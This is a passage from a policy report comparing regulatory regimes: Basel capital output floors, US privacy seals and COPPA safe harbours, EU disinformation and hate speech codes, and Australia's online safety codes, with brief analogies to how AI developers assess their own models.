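European supervisors resisted the output floor. Haselmann and colleagues cite Andreas Dombret, then head of banking supervision at Germany's central bank, who called output floors "a reasonable approach" in October 2015. Thirteen months later he named "not introducing an output floor" as a German priority for the negotiations. They attribute the change to concern for Germany's largest bank, though Dombret may have changed his mind once the likely cost became clearer.

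Nine years after the agreement, the EU has most of the package in force, but the UK and the US are still behind.

| | Position in early December 2026 | Output floor |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Most rules in force since January 2025; main trading rules postponed to January 2027 | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions until the end of 2032 |
| UK | Not in force; main start date 1 January 2027 | 60% in 2027, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
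| US | Final rules not yet adopted | An older law already makes the largest banks meet the higher of the modelled and standard requirements |

Even in the EU, the floor does not yet affect the example bank, because its modelled total is 60 per cent of the standard total and the floor for 2026 is 55 per cent.

American regulators have tried several times to revise bank capital rules. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), a 2023 proposal would have raised core capital requirements by an estimated 16 per cent at the banks it covered. A softer 2024 version would have raised them by 9 per cent at the largest banks. The three federal banking agencies withdrew the 2023 plan in March 2026 and issued new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Schroeder (2026),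 in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month.

When the floor determines a bank's capital requirement, the bank has a reason to choose the riskiest loans within each standard category, as it did under the 1988 rules. The floor also raises requirements for lenders whose loans really are safe, and it does not affect a bank whose model understates risk but still produces a total above the floor.

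### When the regulated firm measures its own risk

Letting banks use their own models helps keep the rules current. A bank can update its model when it begins a new kind of lending, subject to its supervisor's approval, while the Committee took almost six years to agree a new text. But the supervisor then has to check a risk measurement produced by a bank that gains from a low figure, as some of the banks that submitted LIBOR rates did.

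Even with good data, supervisors find it hard to tell whether a bank's model underestimates risk. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 companies and estimates that 1 per cent will default each year, when the true figure is 1.5 per cent. The supervisor expects 10 defaults and sees about 15. But even if the bank's estimate were right and defaults were independent of each other, 15 or more companies would default in about one year out of twelve by chance. Defaults actually cluster in recessions, so a bank can blame a bad year on the economy, and a supervisor may need many years of data to prove otherwise.

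Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better than refining the models further. But simple rules alone would bring back the problems of the 1988 rules, so it makes sense to keep the models and limit how much a firm can gain from a low estimate of its risk. Setting that limit requires an independent measure of risk that is roughly right. Bank supervisors have standard risk weights, which they can base on decades of defaults, but AI developers who test their own models for dangerous capabilities have no comparable record.

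## Privacy seals and safe harbours in the United States

In the late 1990s, an American website that wanted to show it respected privacy could pay a private certifier for a seal. No public authority had approved the certifier or its rules. Since 2001, children's websites have had a stricter system, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, approves the certifiers. Comparing the two systems gives some idea of how much official approval adds.

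### Seals in place of a privacy law

At the time, the United States had no general law on what websites could do with personal data. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) explains that the agency could act against a site that broke its own privacy policy, since that might deceive consumers, but could not require a site to have one. Industry offered seal programmes, a form of self-regulation, to fill the gap. A site paid a fee, followed privacy rules written by the certifier and accepted some monitoring, and in return it could display the certifier's seal. Visitors would then trust the seal instead of reading the policy.

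In 1998 the FTC asked Congress for a law on children's privacy but wanted to give other websites more time to regulate themselves. In July 1999 it told Congress that TRUSTe, the first seal programme, had more than 500 licensees and that its newer rival, BBBOnLine, had 42. It said it was too early to judge either programme.

In February and March 2000, FTC staff examined 335 randomly chosen commercial sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, along with 91 of the 100 busiest sites. They checked whether each site's privacy statements covered four principles: notice of what the site collects, choice over further uses, access to one's own data, and security. They also counted privacy seals and third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising networks follow a visitor from site to site.

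| | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Covered all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Covered notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Displayed a seal | 8% | 45% |
| Sites with a seal that covered all four principles | 52% | 56% |
| Allowed third-party cookies | 57% | 78% |
| Sites with third-party cookies that disclosed them | 22% | 51% |

Sites with seals had better policies than sites without them. Judging from the figures, only about 17 per cent of the sites without seals in the random sample, and 31 per cent of the busy sites without seals, covered all four principles. But almost half of the sites with seals fell short of a very easy standard. A site passed on access, for instance, if it let visitors update an email address.

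In May 2000 the FTC's commissioners voted three to two to issue a report asking Congress for a privacy law. The law would set basic standards, an agency would write the details, and seal programmes would help with compliance. Orson Swindle complained in his dissenting statement that no figures could be high enough to satisfy the majority. He also thought the low scores on access and security reflected real difficulties. He had a point about access, since the FTC's own advisory committee could not agree on what "reasonable access" meant. Congress did not pass the law, and the seal programmes continued.

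### Edelman's test of TRUSTe

Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School studied how sites behaved, whereas FTC staff had read only the sites' statements about themselves. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers to check for spyware. Edelman matched these ratings to the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million popular sites.

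| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. In the same data, 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17 per cent of trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

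TRUSTe's members may have failed more often because they ran complicated sites, with more forms and downloads and so more ways to fail. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect of the seal fell by about half but remained statistically significant. BBBOnLine's better result rests on only three failures and could be due to chance.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would err the other way. It added that some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer members. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

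TRUSTe was right that the ratings measured something other than compliance with its rules. One certified site, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts and shared its users' email addresses, and a test address received 485 messages a week. The site's privacy policy allowed the sharing, and TRUSTe did not limit how much email a site could send. TRUSTe's website seal also had no rule on software downloads, although unwanted advertising programs were by then a serious nuisance. A site could therefore follow TRUSTe's rules and still do things that visitors thought the seal ruled out. Edelman's result is thus partly evidence that the rules were out of date.

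### Why the wrong sites applied

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. If an insurer cannot tell good drivers from bad ones and charges everyone the same, bad drivers have more reason to buy a lot of cover. Similarly, a dubious website has more to gain from a seal than a famous shop that people already trust. Proper checks would reject the dubious site, but if a certifier mostly accepts what applicants report about themselves, as TRUSTe did, such sites can end up over-represented among its members.

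In principle, users should notice that a seal is unreliable and ignore it, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so later, worse members benefit from the good reputation of early ones. By SiteAdvisor's ratings, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This fits Edelman's explanation, but he had to apply recent ratings to old membership lists, so the early figures may leave out bad sites that had since closed.

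Certifiers are likely to check laxly because the companies they certify pay them. TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers are paid for each certification and get nothing for rejecting an applicant. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest, and so do third-party auditors whom AI developers choose and pay.

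TRUSTe's record on enforcement was poor. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after complaints, but the New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy. TRUSTe stated in its own terms that users should not rely on its certifications.

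BBBOnLine was stricter. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and evaluated them in detail, which took time and led to a backlog. It issued only 631 privacy certificates and then closed the programme to new applicants.

This is a problem for Mueller and Yoo's argument that competition weeds out bad standards. Users can abandon a bad wireless standard because they notice when it doesn't work. But websites choose the privacy seal, and the visitors harmed by a bad one can't easily see what happens to their data. Competition between certifiers can then favour the most lenient.

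TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year. The FTC (2015) alleged that it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to settle the case for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. It had also let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC's case concerned TRUSTe's false statements, so it would have been much harder to bring if TRUSTe had never promised annual reviews. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the FTC's chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, still said self-regulation had an important role.

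### The safe harbour for children's websites

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 gave certification a legal basis. Sites and apps aimed at children under 13 must tell parents what information they collect and get verifiable parental consent before collecting it. The FTC sets out the details in its COPPA Rule. Industry groups can write their own guidelines, and if the FTC approves them, it treats any operator that follows them as complying with the rule. *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, by BBB National Programs, which runs one of the approved programmes, calls this a "flexible co-regulatory model".

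The FTC asks for public comments on each application and must decide within 180 days. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, a programme has to meet three conditions:

- Its guidelines must give children substantially the same protection as the FTC's rule, or more.
- It must independently review every member's privacy and security practices at least once a year.
- It must discipline members that break the guidelines, for instance by reporting them publicly or referring repeat offenders to the FTC.

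A safe harbour programme writes its own code but needs FTC approval for every change, and the FTC can revoke its safe harbour status. The FTC doesn't need a separate fallback power because its own rule already covers every operator outside the programmes.

The approval process has affected the guidelines. The FTC rejected a programme called i-SAFE because it would have protected children less than COPPA does, according to Public Knowledge (2024), an advocacy group. The law firm Winston & Strawn reports in *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program* that another applicant, kidSAFE, changed its programme after commenters doubted that it could make members comply.

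FTC oversight has done less to ensure that annual reviews take place. The FTC approved TRUSTe as a COPPA safe harbour in 2001, so TRUSTe had official approval throughout the years when it allegedly missed annual recertifications, although the complaint against it concerned its privacy seals in general. The settlement required TRUSTe to report more about its COPPA work and keep records for ten years. Public Knowledge argues that the FTC monitors programmes infrequently and intervenes only when something serious goes wrong.

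In early 2021 the FTC warned one of the seven programmes, Aristotle, that it might not have monitored its members sufficiently. The FTC found Aristotle's answer inadequate, and staff said they would recommend revocation. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June. According to the FTC, it was the first programme to leave the approved list in two decades, and operators that had paid Aristotle lost their favourable treatment. MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* reports that the company denied intentionally departing from COPPA's standards.

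The threat of revocation therefore worked, but only after the FTC noticed a problem, nine years after it approved Aristotle. Revocation also penalises members that followed the guidelines, because every member loses the safe harbour.

### Apps, tracking and the 2025 rule

Children had meanwhile moved from websites to apps. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, built a system that automatically tested how Android apps handled personal data, and applied it to 5,855 of the most popular free apps for children. A majority potentially violated COPPA, mainly because of software components from other companies. Android Authority (2018) reported that some of the apps with potential violations had safe harbour approval. An automated test cannot settle whether each app broke the law, but it can find data transfers that a reviewer who reads the privacy policy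 would miss and that the developer may not know about.

The FTC was slow to change its own rule. It amended the rule in January 2013, began the next review in July 2019 and published the result in April 2025, according to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). That review took 69 months, as long as the Basel Committee spent on Basel II. Most operators had until April 2026 to comply. The new rule covers biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, bans companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, and lets parents consent to a service while refusing most sharing of data with third parties.

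Programmes could have adopted such protections earlier, since their guidelines are allowed to be stricter than the rule. But they had little commercial reason to, because members could move to a less demanding competitor. They also had to send the FTC revised guidelines within six months of the new rule's publication, so in practice the timing of updates to the industry codes depended on the regulator's slow revision of its rule.

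The 2025 rule requires the programmes to disclose more. They must publish lists of their members and the products they have certified, and update them every six months, so parents can check whether a seal is genuine. Their annual reports to the FTC must now name every member, including those that left, describe the programme's business model and include copies of consumer complaints about violations. The FTC can use these reports to question a programme that receives many complaints but disciplines no members.

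The rule also explicitly requires annual reviews to cover data security. kidSAFE objected that this was beyond the programmes' competence and would force them to raise their fees. Another programme, run by the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), said the requirement would turn programmes into auditors of security systems. A third, the Children's Advertising Review Unit, replied that it had reviewed security for more than 20 years. The two objections raise doubts about a system that relies on private expertise.

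The FTC declined to make programmes publish their assessments of individual members. It argued that the assessments contain confidential information and that publishing them might discourage programmes from identifying problems. This is a reasonable concern, but the decision leaves parents unable to compare how strict the programmes are.

The FTC also decided against new rules on conflicts of interest. In 2021 Samuel Levine, then acting head of its consumer protection bureau, saw "a clear conflict of interest" in programmes that depend on fees from the companies they police. Four years later the FTC decided that better reporting was enough. It had received few comments on the issue, and the ESRB denied that the conflict was inherent, citing the FTC's "robust" oversight. Members still pay the programmes that review them, so a programme that becomes stricter risks losing members.

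The FTC may not take another twelve years to change the rule. In January 2026 it held a workshop on age verification that previewed possible amendments, and in February it issued a policy statement to encourage the technology, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Signals Relaxed COPPA Enforcement for Age-Verification Technologies* (2026). The agency can issue a policy statement much faster than a new rule, though the statement mainly describes how it intends to enforce the existing one.

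Programmes must also report on the technology they use to assess members, first by April 2028 and then every three years. The FTC refused to set minimum standards for this technology because the tools keep changing, and it expects its staff to object if a programme's tools are inadequate. Without specifying the software, it could have required programmes to run members' apps and record where the data goes, as Reyes and colleagues had already done for thousands of apps in 2018.

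## European codes on disinformation and hate speech

The European Union has two codes on what users post on large online platforms, one on disinformation and one on illegal hate speech. Both began as voluntary promises without legal effect, and in 2025 the EU recognised them under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms. Most of the evidence on the disinformation code comes from the platforms' own reports. For the hate speech code, outside groups send test notices and record how the platforms respond.

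### The platforms' first code

In April 2018 the Commission called for a code against disinformation, which it defined as verifiably false or misleading information that people spread for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. Much of this is legal, so platforms could not deal with it by enforcing existing law alone. A working group of large platforms and advertising associations wrote the code, and a "sounding board" of media, academics and civil society groups could only advise. The code came out on 26 September, five months after the Commission's call, and Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it in October.

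The EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation had 15 commitments, covering advertising revenue, political adverts, fake accounts, and help for users and researchers. Each signatory chose the commitments that suited its services and reported once a year on its own progress. The only possible penalty was expulsion by the other signatories.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) covered the code's first year. It drew on the platforms' reports, a consultancy's interviews and surveys, a report on the 2019 European elections, and monitoring by ERGA, the group of national media regulators. The Commission found some real changes, such as the main platforms opening public libraries of political adverts in the EU for the first time, where researchers could see, for instance, who was paying for the adverts.

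Most of the platforms' other figures were of little use for judging the code. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, but that figure was global. ERGA complained that platforms tended to give totals for the whole EU, so national regulators could not tell what had happened in their own countries. The signatories had also promised to choose an outside organisation to review their reports, but never managed to engage one. Both ERGA and the consultants recommended a legal backstop.

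### The 2022 version

In May 2021 the Commission published guidance on what a stronger code should contain, and the signatories finished the new text 13 months later, in June 2022. The signatories still controlled the wording, but fact-checkers and civil society groups now took part, and the Commission had largely set the agenda.

The biggest change was in reporting. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, explain that the new code split its commitments into measures, most of which required platforms to answer set questions or report set figures. Commitment 27, for example, obliged platforms to help set up and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted data. Platforms had to state how much they had paid towards it and how many research projects had received access. The largest platforms reported every six months, partly by country, on a template that media regulators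 drew up.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the text | Platforms and advertising associations | A wider group of signatories, following Commission guidance | The 2022 text, with few changes |
| Size | 15 commitments | 44 commitments, 128 measures | 43 commitments, 128 measures |
| Checks on the largest platforms | Their own yearly reports | Their own reports every six months | The same, plus a yearly independent audit |
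| Legal effect | None | None | Benchmark for duties under the DSA |

The 2022 version also added provisions on generative AI. The Commission's assessment had listed deepfakes among the techniques that the first code did not properly cover. Under Commitment 14 of the new version, platforms were to agree on which behaviour counts as manipulative, including malicious deepfakes. Commitment 15 covered their policies on manipulative uses of AI-generated content, and Commitment 20 covered tools that show where a picture or video came from and how it was edited. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the text was final. The provisions on AI were three years old when the code gained legal effect in July 2025.

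### Twitter leaves

Mündges and Park led a team that graded the first reports under the new code, a total of 859 pages. Two people assessed each measure, and the lead authors settled disagreements. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), Google scored 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, and Microsoft 1.9. Even with Twitter excluded, 49 per cent of the measures lacked some of the required explanation and 58 per cent lacked some of the required data. Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time when asked about tools that teach users to judge information critically.

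Twitter scored 1.0, the lowest possible mark, and all its answers were deficient. It left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds* says the Commission reacted strongly. But the Commission could do nothing under the code, because expulsion does not deter a company that wants to leave.

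Three months later, in August 2023, the DSA gave the Commission more power over the largest platforms. They must now assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, whether or not they have signed a code. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X, as Twitter is now called, €120 million under the DSA, partly over its advertising library and researchers' access to data. The disinformation code covers both subjects, but leaving the code was not one of the breaches. Unlike Australia's online safety regulator, the Commission still cannot write a binding code itself.

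### Legal effect, and fewer promises

According to Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, the signatories asked for recognition under the DSA in October 2024. The Commission and a board of national regulators agreed in February 2025, with effect from 1 July.

Signing the code remains voluntary. For the largest platforms, the European Commission says full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk, and calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for compliance. Independent auditors check every year whether platforms have kept the commitments they chose. The code offers less protection than a safe harbour, because the Commission can still decide that a platform following it has broken the law.

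A platform that stays out of a code is expected to show that its own measures work at least as well, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. Recital 104 of the DSA, an explanatory passage, adds that refusing to take part without a proper explanation can count against the platform.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that signed the code, also compared the measures that 11 services accepted in 2022 with those they accepted in January 2025, shortly before recognition. The number of accepted measures fell by 31 per cent. The figures below come from its *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), with three administrative chapters combined.

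| Subject | Measures accepted in 2022 | In 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Other advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code | 365 | 313 | −14% |
| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

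More than half of the measures that remain are about running the code.

Some of the cuts had a reasonable explanation. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they no longer needed the measures on political adverts because they had banned such adverts. The chapter on political adverts accounts for about a fifth of the total reduction. Democracy Reporting International still wants the companies to report how they enforce the bans, since political actors in Romania had got around TikTok's. Every platform dropped Commitment 27, on vetting researchers, but the DSA now has its own procedure for this.

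Other explanations for dropping commitments were weaker. LinkedIn left the whole fact-checking chapter because it considered the measures out of proportion to its risks, although its own risk assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as "high". It also dropped Commitment 20, saying it would have to develop its own tools for tracing edited content, although the code lists an existing standard, C2PA, as a suitable solution. Microsoft withdrew its search engine Bing from Commitments 14 and 15, which left Bing with no commitments on deepfakes under the code. Google withdrew Search and YouTube from the fact-checking chapter too. TikTok would keep some of its fact-checking commitments only if similar services did the same, and Meta kept most of its own but said it might reconsider.

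Giving the code legal effect probably caused part of this retreat. Commitments are more burdensome once an auditor checks them, and LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges". But Meta had announced the end of its American fact-checking programme two weeks before the new lists came out, and a new US administration was hostile to European rules on platforms. The comparison cannot separate the effect of legal status from that of politics. Still, a regulator that gives legal weight to a code should expect signatories to promise less if they can choose their own commitments.

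### What platforms report and what users see

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) assessed eight commitments for the first half of 2024, before the cuts. Two reviewers graded each service's report on how complete and verifiable it was, and 91 experts from 25 countries answered a survey about their experience with the platforms. Of the 32 grades in the summary for Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok, four were "high", 16 "partial" and 12 "low". Microsoft got a "low" on all eight commitments.

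Grades for platforms' reports did not always match the experts' ratings of their conduct. TikTok's report on researchers' access to data was graded "high", but the experts rated its support for research "poor". Meta's report was graded "partial" and its support for research "excellent". Grading also involves judgement. Botan and Meyer gave Google a "high" for cooperation with fact-checkers, while Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, rated it "partial" and referred readers to the earlier report for details. Botan's article covers fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, who rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people.

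Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) tried to measure what users see. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that has signed the code, and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The posts dealt with health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics. Professional fact-checkers judged 500 posts for each platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be chosen.

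About 25 per cent of the sampled posts on TikTok contained false or misleading information, compared with 15 per cent on Facebook, 12 on YouTube, 11 on X, 8 on Instagram and 1 on LinkedIn. The sample doesn't represent everything users see, because the researchers chose topics prone to misinformation and searched partly for terms such as "climate scam". X had a lower share than TikTok and Facebook despite having left the code. LinkedIn's low figure somewhat supports its claim that it doesn't need the fact-checking measures. But the platforms differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence of the code's effect.

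AI-generated posts made up 24 per cent of misleading posts on TikTok and 19 per cent on YouTube. Across all six platforms, only 16.5 per cent of misleading AI-generated posts had a visible label. Some of these AI-generated posts showed invented doctors giving health advice.

Researchers still depend on the platforms' willingness to share data. Science Feedback cited the DSA when it asked all six platforms for a random sample of public posts, but only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube offered technical access to the data, which took more work to use. No platform provided records of what it pays the accounts that spread false claims.

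The code was still operating in late 2026. According to the European Commission, the platforms had published reports on July to December 2025, the first six months after recognition took effect. New members were also joining, including QuotaClimat, a French group working on media coverage of climate, which signed on 27 October at the Commission's invitation. Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, writes that for many civil society groups the code is the only way to deal with the large platforms directly.

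### Test notices on hate speech

The hate speech code has had a simple outside check almost from the start. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the Commission to review most notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In repeated rounds using the same method, civil society groups and a few public bodies reported posts they considered illegal under national law, and recorded how quickly the company reviewed each post and whether it removed it. In spring 2022, 36 organisations in 21 countries sent 3,634 notices over about six weeks, according to the European Commission's *7th evaluation of the Code of Conduct* (2022).

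| Results published | Facebook removed | YouTube removed | Twitter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

Removals rose steeply in the first two years. Performance declined after 2020, most clearly in speed. Companies reviewed 90.4 per cent of notices within 24 hours in the 2020 results, 81 per cent in 2021 and 64.4 per cent in 2022. The average removal rate was 71 per cent in 2020, 62.5 per cent in 2021 and 63.6 per cent in 2022. The decline began before Musk bought Twitter, and the figures do not show why.

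The average removal rates also depend on which platforms the groups send notices to. Twitter received 30 per cent of the notices in 2022 and removed less than half of the reported posts. Without Twitter, the average would have been about 71 per cent instead of 63.6, so a change in the mix of notices can be mistaken for a change in companies' conduct. The groups did not choose posts at random, so their results do not measure how common hate speech is. Companies also removed posts more often when notices came through special channels for trusted organisations than when they came through channels open to the public. The gap was 25.4 percentage points, up from 13.5 a year earlier.

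On 20 January 2025, the EU recognised a revised hate speech code, the "Code of conduct+", under the DSA. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* pointed out that the companies had asked for this, although several were cutting their commitments on disinformation that same month. They may have found the hate speech code easier to accept because it concerns illegal content, which they have to deal with anyway. The revised code requires companies to let a network of "monitoring reporters" test them, according to Lacourt of the European Audiovisual Observatory. It also raises the target for reviewing notices within 24 hours from a majority to two thirds, on a best-efforts basis.

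The first test of the revised code took place in November and December 2025, three and a half years after the previous test, and the results came out in April 2026. X was among the platforms that received notices, according to CADE's *First results published under revised EU code on illegal hate speech*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* records that the 41 reporters sent 3,356 notices, and that companies reviewed 57.7 per cent of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6 per cent of the posts. The share reviewed within 24 hours would have met the 2016 target but was well below the new one. The review and removal rates were both lower than in 2022.

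### The objection about censorship

Digital Journal reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked EU rules as "censorship" in January 2025. A more precise objection to codes like these is that a government normally has to pass a law to restrict lawful speech and defend it in court, but can avoid this by getting platforms to "volunteer". The platforms then remove posts under their own terms of service, so users have no law or official decision to challenge. The 2018 disinformation code did little to prevent this. The Commission's own assessment noted that the code required no complaint procedure for people whose posts or accounts a platform had wrongly restricted.

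The EU replies that companies are free to refuse. The disinformation code includes fact-checking but does not require it. Events partly support this reply, since Twitter left without a penalty for leaving and the other companies dropped almost a third of their measures. Many of the measures concern advertising, labels or access to data, and do not require platforms to remove anything. The DSA now requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post, and to let users appeal.

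Recognition has made the reply less convincing, though. A large platform that refuses to take part may now have to justify its refusal to a regulator that can impose very large fines, and a cautious company may sign just to avoid the argument. The choice of measurements could add to the pressure. Science Feedback, which designed its indicators for use in enforcement, also publishes a broader figure for "problematic" content, which includes posts that support a false narrative without making a false claim. That figure reached about 43 per cent on TikTok. Platforms would have a reason to suppress posts that are neither illegal nor false if the Commission judged them by it.

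The hate speech code is easier to defend because the groups report only posts they consider illegal. But they can be wrong, and Facebook disagreed with them in 15.5 per cent of cases in 2022. A company that removed every reported post without reading it would get a perfect score. The Commission could correct this by having independent lawyers examine a sample of the removed posts and publishing how many were lawful.

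## Australia's online safety codes

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has a fallback power over platforms that the European Commission lacks, and has used it. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations write the first draft of the rules, but a registered code binds every company in its part of the industry, including those that opposed it. In November 2026 Parliament passed a law meant to replace the codes.

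### How a draft becomes binding

The Act divides the industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines, app stores and hosting.

1. The Commissioner asks associations that represent a section to write a code by a set date.
2. The associations publish a draft, take comments from the public and submit a text.
3. The Commissioner decides whether the text provides "appropriate community safeguards". According to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety statement regarding industry codes and standards*, she must give industry the first chance to draft, and can register only a code that passes this test.
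4. If she refuses to register the code, she can write an industry standard herself.

Manufacturers can ignore the EU's common specifications if they prove compliance another way, but an Australian industry standard is compulsory. The Commissioner can seek a penalty as soon as a company breaks a standard, but a company that breaks a code first receives a direction to comply and risks a penalty only if it disobeys. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

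Industry writes the first draft of a code and has some say over which bodies write it. In 2024 the eSafety Commissioner added the Digital Industry Group, whose members include Google and Meta, to the bodies responsible for the equipment code, and removed the games industry's association from the group writing the websites code. Her *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* records that industry had asked for both changes.

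### The two codes refused in 2023

The first round of codes covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for eight codes in April 2022. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the associations submitted their drafts in November, she warned them in February 2023 that the drafts would probably fail, and they submitted revised versions on 31 March.

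On 1 June 2023 the eSafety Commissioner accepted five codes, covering social media, internet providers, app stores, hosting and equipment. They took effect on 16 December 2023. She refused two others because they lacked appropriate safeguards (eSafety Commissioner, 2023). One covered email, messaging, online games and dating services, and the other covered most websites and apps, along with online file storage.

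Her main objection concerned images of child abuse that investigators had already identified. Companies can find copies of these images by comparing digital fingerprints, and she thought the drafts required too few messaging and storage services to do so. This looks like an attempt at what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, since the drafts would have spared companies an expensive duty on services where abusers exchange material. But companies also had a respectable reason to resist. End-to-end encryption prevents even the company from reading messages, so it is hard to check them without making them less private, and privacy campaigners also opposed such checks.

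Inman Grant then had to write the two standards herself. She published drafts in November 2023 and registered the final texts on 21 June 2024. They took effect on 22 December 2024, almost 19 months after she refused the codes. For the last 12 of those months, social media companies had binding rules on this material while messaging and storage services had none.

The standards require companies to assess the risk that people will use their services for illegal material, and higher-risk services have more duties. Many messaging and storage services must detect and remove known child abuse and terrorist material where technically feasible. After Apple and others objected to the drafts, the Commissioner made clear that companies do not have to weaken their encryption, though they must then take other suitable steps. The standard on websites also covers "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary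 photographs into fake nudes, and platforms that distribute AI models.

### Generative AI in search engines

The draft code for search engines was out of date before the Commissioner could register it. It was written for services that find pages other people have made. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Google announced similar plans. A search engine could now produce its own material, which rules about search results might not cover. Baker McKenzie's *Australia moves on online safety* (2023) reports that the Commissioner sent the code back for revision. She gave the associations four weeks to submit a new text.

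| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 April 2022 | The Commissioner asks for the code |
| 1 September 2022 | The associations publish a draft |
| 18 November 2022 | They submit it |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces the Bing chatbot |
| 31 March 2023 | The associations submit a revised draft |
| 1 June 2023 | The Commissioner sends it back |
| 12 September 2023 | She registers a new version |
| 12 March 2024 | The code takes effect |

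The new version requires search companies to stop their AI features from producing artificial child abuse material, and to keep such material out of search results. It came into force 13 months after Microsoft's announcement. The correction was fairly quick. The Commissioner registered the new text 15 weeks after sending the old one back, and the code took effect three months later than the other five.

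The search companies knew their own plans before the regulator did, which is the advantage Mueller and Yoo claim for industry drafting. The associations had seven weeks after Microsoft's announcement to revise the draft, but the Commissioner still had to insist on the update. She was also lucky with the timing, because if Microsoft had launched its chatbot a few months later, she would probably have already registered the old text, and industry would have had to draft, consult on and submit a replacement.

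### Age-restricted material and AI companions

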